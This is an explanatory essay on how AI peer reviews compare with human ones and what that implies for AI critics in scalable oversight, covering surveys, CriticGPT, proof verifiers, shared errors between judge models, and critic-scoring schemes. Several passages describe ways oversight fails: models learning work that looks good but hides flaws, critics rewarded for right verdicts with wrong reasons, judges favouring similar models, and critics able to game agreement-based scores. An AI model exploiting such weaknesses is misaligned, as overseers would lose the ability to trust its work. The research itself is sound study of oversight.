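After the AAAI-26 pilot, Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 responses from authors and members of the programme committee. Each response rated one AI or human review by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to +2. The AI reviews came out ahead on six of the nine criteria. These are the five largest leads and the three criteria on which they were behind:

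| Criterion | AI average compared with human average |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raises points not previously considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggests improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggests improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Is thorough | 0.48 better |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
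| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |

Respondents thus thought the AI reviews found more technical errors in the papers but also made more technical errors of their own. Both could be true if the AI reviews contained more technical criticism.

The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews assessed a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Respondents also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow understanding of the research area. The complaint about shallow understanding resembles what scientists in the *Nature* study said about field norms, although these respondents work mostly in AI, a subject that language models should handle well.

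Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper.

The survey was voluntary, and authors returned 575 responses about AI reviews, compared with 2,500 about human ones. Nearly 23,000 papers had received an AI review, so those 575 responses may come from authors with unusually strong opinions. Authors may also have been kinder to the AI review because it had no score and made no recommendation to reject.

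Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues (2026) with nearly the opposite result, in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. From these studies and a few others, Li concludes that AI review is generally not better "when you ask the authors or the reviewers". The AAAI survey, by far the largest study Li discusses, doesn't fit that conclusion very well.

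Authors are also unreliable judges of criticism. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works through a paper's main text and appendix separately before writing a review. Authors who used it found it helpful, but they disagreed with the weaknesses it listed more than with any other part of the reviews. Teo and colleagues note that authors often react to human reviews the same way. An author may reject a criticism as generic because it is generic, or because addressing it would require a three-month experiment.

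### Why the studies disagree

King and Worthington summarise two journal studies from 2026 that also had conflicting results. Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors of a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews were AI-written. The AI reviews came from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and the editors preferred them to the human ones on five of the seven criteria.

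| Study | AI reviewer | Human reviews | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | GPT-5.2 with tools, at most five items | Best journal review of each paper | Scientists in the subfield | AI as good or better on 48.6% of papers |
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 with web search | Paid reviews of drafts | GPT-5.5 and former editors | AI won 132 of 134 and 26 of 30 |
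| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5 working in stages | Conference reviews | Authors and committee members | AI ahead on six of nine criteria |
| Rajakumar and colleagues | ChatGPT | Reviews for *BMJ Open* | Comparison of the points raised | Humans more detailed and varied |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Reviews for a cardiology journal | Two editors | AI ahead on five of seven criteria |

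How well AI reviews compare with human ones depends heavily on which human reviews are used. The scientists in the *Nature* study rated GPT-5.2 at least as good as the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers and at least as good as the lowest-rated human on 73.4%. The same scientists judged the same AI reviews in both comparisons. But the choice of reviewers can't explain King and Worthington's result, because their human reviewers were probably better than average.

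Differences between the judges may explain more. GPT-5.5 nearly always preferred the AI review, the editors preferred it 87% of the time, and the scientists who knew the papers well rated GPT-5.2 about as highly as the best human reviewer. So the AI's advantage was smaller when the judge knew more about the paper. But the scientists rated older models, so some of the difference could come from progress between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8.

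The studies also used measures that favour different kinds of reviewer. Rajakumar and colleagues apparently counted varied points, which favours a reviewer who writes a lot. Kim, Yoon and colleagues measured the share of criticisms that are good, which favours one who stops after the best few. AAAI's reviews were not limited to a few criticisms, and respondents complained about their length.

Tools and special prompts seem to have only a modest effect on the overall quality of AI reviews. In King and Worthington's study, Claude averaged 8.7 with web search and a purpose-written prompt, and about 8.1 with only the human reviewers' guidelines. Human reviews averaged 6.0, so Claude kept more than three quarters of its lead without the extras. The exception was advice on sources, where Claude won every comparison when it had web search but only 62% when it didn't. A study of a chatbot without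 web search might therefore find that the chatbot's reviews are good on methods but poor on the literature.

### Results for newer models

Kim, Yoon and colleagues built a benchmark from 78 of the papers in their study to test newer models without another 469 hours of expert work. A language model replaces the scientists as judge. Precision and recall mean much the same as in the PaperCritic study, except that a criticism must be good on all three questions and the known good criticisms all come from human reviewers.

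| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% |

Each of the three newer versions improved on one measure and got worse on the other, so none is clearly better than the one before it. The limit on how many criticisms a model may make had a larger effect. When the researchers raised the limit for GPT-5.4 from five to fifteen, it made about twice as many criticisms, and its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3% without any loss of precision.

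The precision figures are doubtful because the automated judge rated some models' criticisms far more favorably than the scientists had. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as good on all three questions, while the judge gave that rating to 88.9%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 50.2% and 53.4%. The benchmark's use of new reviews and slightly fewer papers is unlikely to explain why the gap between the two models grew from about 10 points to about 36.

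Kim, Yoon and colleagues tested models as possible judges on criticisms that two scientists had rated, and found that the models agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. This is a weak test for correctness and evidence, because the scientists answered yes so often that a judge that always said yes would also have agreed with them most of the time.

Claude Opus 5 is newer than any of these, and the only comparable figure for it is its precision of 29.3% in the PaperCritic study. That is less than half of what the scientists gave GPT-5.2, but PaperCritic's standard was stricter. A criticism had to bear on one of the paper's main claims, and many useful criticisms of methods or figures don't, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI reviewers have become worse.

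## What this means for using AI critics to supervise AI work

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the kinds of answer people rate highly more likely. If the raters overlook a flaw, the model can learn to produce work that looks good but contains that flaw. This risk grows as the work becomes harder for people to judge.

*Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI work that people can't fully check by themselves. In one method, a model does a task, a critic (another model or a copy of the same one) writes criticisms of the result, and a person reads them before rating the result. The criticisms can also be used directly in training, without a person reading them. An AI reviewer is a critic of research papers, so what researchers have learned about its template objections may apply to other critics too.

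### Early critics and their false alarms

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether AI criticisms help people find flaws in short summaries. Some of the summaries had a flaw that their human writers had deliberately made hard to spot. Other people found the planted flaw 45% of the time when shown up to eight AI criticisms, and 27% of the time without them. The help didn't make them noticeably less accurate. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted group's criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted group's.

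The results for the model's own summaries are harder to interpret because nobody had planted flaws in them. People with AI help found fault with 78% of these summaries, compared with 54% for people without it, but some of the extra complaints may have been undeserved. The critic had to write a criticism even when a summary was perfect, so the existence of a criticism was no evidence of a flaw. However, people also saw the model's estimate of how likely each criticism was to be helpful.

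Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could detect a bad summary without being able to describe what was wrong with it. A vague criticism may therefore still indicate a real flaw in the work.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to critique computer code. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what a good critique should mention. On code with ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

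CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did. When the researchers had it write longer critiques, it caught more real bugs but also made more false and trivial complaints. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% excludes answers in which the critic found nothing wrong.

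### Critics for code and proofs since 2025

AI critics for code are now in everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer at OpenAI that can search a whole codebase and run the code. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. They decide whether a comment is worth making with this formula:

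value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour of debugging, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. If the reviewer is right half the time, the average comment saves 15 minutes (30 − 5 − 10). If it is right one time in five, the average comment wastes nine minutes (12 − 5 − 16). Trębacz and colleagues accept that the reviewer will miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, arguing that programmers stop using a tool that is too noisy.

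Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% when OpenAI's coding agent had written all the code under review. These figures suggest many of the comments are useful, but programmers may also make a harmless change because it takes less time than arguing.

Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitivity acceptable in critics used for training, because no programmer has to read the false alarms. But they warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy such a critic may become overly cautious or stylised. For example, a critic that always criticises code for missing error handling could teach a model to add it everywhere.

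Training can also reward a critic for the right verdict with the wrong reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to find errors in mathematical proofs and give each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on how close the score was to an expert's:

reward = 1 − |model's score − expert's score|

Suppose a proof deserves 0 because step 5 is wrong. A critic that gives it 0 because of an imaginary gap in step 3 still gets the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, a "meta-verifier", to rate whether the reported errors exist and justify the score, and multiplied the critic's reward by that rating. The average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. These ratings came from the same meta-verifier used to train the critic, so the true improvement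 may be smaller.

*Critique-RL* (2025) reports that a critic didn't become effective when it was rewarded only for whether another model's answer ended up correct. It also needed a direct reward for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The argument from peer review

The results on AI reviewers suggest an argument against relying on critics:

1. Overseers rely on critics most when they can't check the work themselves.
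2. A criticism is evidence of a flaw only if the critic is more likely to make it when the flaw is present.
3. Some AI reviewers raise objections whether or not the flaw is present.
4. Therefore, a long critique can make overseers more confident without giving them any information about the work.

There is some evidence that people without expertise rely on AI too much. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, then had them judge its answers to questions outside their knowledge. In one experiment, participants researched the answers online, with or without GPT-4's advice on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. In another experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers improved people's accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

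Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. They concluded that some participants had simply known things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

An overseer who can't check the work may still be able to check a criticism of it. Anyone can look at Table 2 of the pneumonia paper and see that objection D is false. An overseer who would never have thought of objection C can still check it by comparing the lists of patients in the training and test sets. Shao and colleagues found that models are also better at checking reported errors than at finding them.

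Some criticisms are still hard to check. If a critic says that something is missing, the overseer may have to search the whole work. An overseer from outside the field also can't easily tell whether a true criticism matters. For example, GPT-5.2 asked physicists at CERN to publish details that their field doesn't expect.

The premise about evidence is Bayes' rule, but a criticism can be useful without being evidence. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model revised its answers after reading a weaker model's criticisms. The best criticisms helped even though they were not necessarily about the answer it was revising. They may have worked as general advice, such as a reminder of a common mistake. "Evaluate on more datasets" could improve a study in the same way, but if the critic writes it every time, it doesn't help an overseer decide whether the study is sound.

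General advice can also do harm. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) added an AI critic to an automated search for good machine learning models. Because the search kept the best result so far, it could tolerate random errors, but not errors that kept pushing it in the same direction. A template objection seems likely to cause the second kind, because the critic repeats the same advice whatever the situation. More capable critics did less harm.

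The claim that AI reviewers object regardless of the flaw rests partly on tests of old models, such as those Dycke and Gurevych tested. Newer models find nearly all the errors researchers insert into clinical trial reports, but their false-alarm rate is unknown, and GPT-5.1 often invented weaknesses when researchers asked for them.

*PRISM* (2026) estimates how often AI reviewers invent flaws in ordinary reviews. The rate was about 3.6% for REVIEWER2 and 16.2% for CycleReviewer. The real rates are probably higher, because the model that checked the flaws rarely rejected them, especially generic ones. REVIEWER2 also found 64% of a pool of critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews.

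The argument is weaker for code and proofs than for research papers. A programmer can often tell whether a bug exists by running the program, and mathematicians usually agree on whether a step follows. But scientists in the same subfield agreed only about 60% of the time on how significant a criticism of a paper was.

The conclusion therefore holds mainly when criticisms take a lot of work to check and nobody knows how often the critic raises false alarms. Even then, a long critique can be informative. CriticGPT's longer critiques contained more real bugs as well as more false ones, so an overseer would have learned more from them by checking each point, but would have been misled by only counting the points. *The Critic Can Hurt* recommends comparing results with and without a critic before trusting it, which would also show whether its advice is worth the time.

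### Why a second critic may add little

Asking several AI critics instead of one helps an overseer less when the critics tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three critics wrongly raises a certain objection against 10% of sound papers. If their errors are independent, all three will raise it against only one sound paper in a thousand. If all three raise it out of the same habit, they will raise it against the same one in ten, and the second and third critics add nothing. Real critics are probably somewhere in between. AI reviewers of *Nature* papers repeated one another's criticisms about three times as much as human reviewers did, though some of those criticisms were correct.

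Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of shared errors called CAPA. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy. For multiple-choice questions, it works like this:

observed agreement = the average over all questions of [ the sum over the options of p₁ × p₂ ]

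chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × the average of 1 / (k − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to an option, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would.

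Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. If they give the same answer to 86% of the questions, CAPA is (0.86 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.6. Here is one way that could happen, compared with independent models:

| | Independent models | CAPA of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
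| Both give the same wrong answer | 1% | 11% |
| They give different answers | 35% | 14% |

Each model is wrong on 20% of the questions. If the models are independent, the second repeats only one in 20 of the first one's errors, so disagreement exposes nearly all of them. In the other column, the second model repeats more than half of the first one's errors.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. Nine judges decided, without an answer key, whether other models' answers were correct. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but with accuracy held constant it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 across judges. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's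 answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although their real accuracies on the multiple-choice versions of the questions were 41% and 51%.

When a weak model labelled the training data for a stronger one, the stronger model also improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. So the best second critic may be one that makes different mistakes from the first, even if it is less accurate.

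Such critics may be getting harder to find. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the trend may have changed. The study also used only multiple-choice questions, and its correlations don't prove that similarity causes the bias. To measure shared errors in written criticisms, researchers would have to decide when two criticisms make the same mistake.

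### Training critics on AI reviews

Critics could become more alike if they learn from one another. AI-written reviews now appear in public collections such as ICLR's, and developers may use these to train new reviewers. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, studied the effect in a controlled experiment:

1. They trained a small Llama model on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023.
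2. This model wrote reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024.
3. They trained four copies of it further on 2024 reviews, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% were its own and the rest came from the conference.
4. Each copy reviewed the same 2,000 papers, none of which had appeared in training.

| | No AI reviews in step 3 | Only AI reviews in step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers rated 6 | 33.4% | 40.0% |
| Papers rated 3 | 20.1% | 11.2% |
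| Average distance between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.142 |
| Spread of reviews across papers | 0.609 | 0.579 |

The last two rows come from embeddings, and lower numbers mean the reviews are more alike. When the same model wrote three reviews of one paper, those reviews became about 11% more similar, and reviews of different papers became about 5% less varied. Most of the loss of variety across papers had already happened at 33% AI reviews.

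Training on AI reviews also made the model more lenient with weak papers. When the conference's reviewers had given a 3, the copy trained without AI reviews gave a 5 or 6 in 54.7% of cases, compared with 68.5% for the copy trained only on AI reviews. An overseer would probably mind this more than the loss of variety, because bad work is harder to spot when a critic scores it closer to the middle of the scale.

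Ho and colleagues print both copies' criticisms of one paper. The copy trained only on AI reviews complained repeatedly that the results were "not convincing enough". It named Table 1 once but never gave a reason. The other copy's criticisms were more varied but hardly specific. Two of the four were that the paper lacked a detailed discussion of its limitations and of its possible applications. The template objections therefore didn't originate in the AI reviews in the training data, which is consistent with what Gao and colleagues found when they trained a model to imitate human reviewers.

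A second round of training on AI reviews made the models' reviews even more alike. Ho and colleagues compared models whose predecessor had trained on a mix containing 33% AI reviews with models whose predecessor had trained on none. When both groups then trained on the same share of AI reviews, the first group's reviews of the same paper were 3% to 8% closer together. This difference almost disappeared when both groups trained only on the conference's reviews. Fresh human reviews may therefore prevent much of the damage, but they are becoming harder to get from conferences where many reviewers use AI.

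The experiment used one small model, and similar embeddings can reflect a similar style. It also didn't test whether the reviews became less correct.

Training on AI output doesn't always have this effect. In the last two rounds of training their proof critic, Shao and colleagues replaced all the experts' scores with automatic ones. The critic analysed each proof several times, and a reported error counted only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. Shao and colleagues report that the resulting scores agreed well with experts' judgments. Ho and colleagues removed badly formed and repetitive reviews but didn't check whether the criticisms were true, which would have been much harder for research papers than for proofs.

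### Scoring critics without known answers

Planted flaws provide known answers, but they may differ from the mistakes AI systems make. An alternative is to reward critics for agreeing more about the same paper than about different papers. Their agreement across different papers shows how much they would agree out of habit.

Suppose critics say only whether a paper's test set contains patients from its training set, and 20% of papers have this flaw. The score is the agreement on the same paper minus the agreement on different papers:

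| Pair of critics | Same paper | Different papers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both object exactly when the flaw is present | 100% | 68% | 32 |
| Both object to every paper | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both object whenever the title contains "deep learning" (half of all papers) | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| One objects to the flaw, the other to the title | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The rule rightly gives no credit to critics that object to everything. But if the title is unrelated to the flaw, two critics that react to the title score higher than two that are always right. A careful critic paired with one that reacts to the title scores 0, and could raise its score by reacting to the title too. The rule also rewards shared errors. If both critics misread the same complicated tables, their verdicts on those papers will match each other and differ from their verdicts on other papers, just as if they had found a real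 flaw.

Robertson and Koyejo apply the idea to free text by testing whether two texts are about the same source. Their guarantee against gaming doesn't cover critics that add details just to match each other, and they didn't try the test on such critics.

They did test about 30 ways of writing a review on 100 ICLR papers. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the reviews except the real ones. It also judged them in two ways, by the same-source test and by choosing the better of two reviews. All the scores run from 0 to 1:

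| Kind of review | Same-source test | Choice of the better review, with the paper | Choice of the better review, without the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.901 | 0.698 | 0.909 |
| Low effort, from very brief notes | 0.894 | 0.539 | 0.777 |
| Misreports the results | 0.893 | 0.565 | 0.750 |
| Misdescribes the method | 0.758 | 0.615 | 0.913 |
| Real ICLR review | 0.818 | 0.436 | 0.383 |

The same-source test gave lower scores to reviews that misdescribed the method, whereas the judge without the paper rated those reviews slightly above faithful ones. But the test barely distinguished faithful reviews from lazy ones or from those that misreported the results. All the AI reviews began with a summary of the paper, which probably made it easy to tell when two reviews were about the same paper.

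Robertson and Koyejo also measured how often a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair in which one was misleading or lazy. Guessing would give 50%. The same-source test reached 70% to 77% on translations and summaries but only 54% on peer reviews. The other methods they tried on reviews all did slightly worse than guessing.
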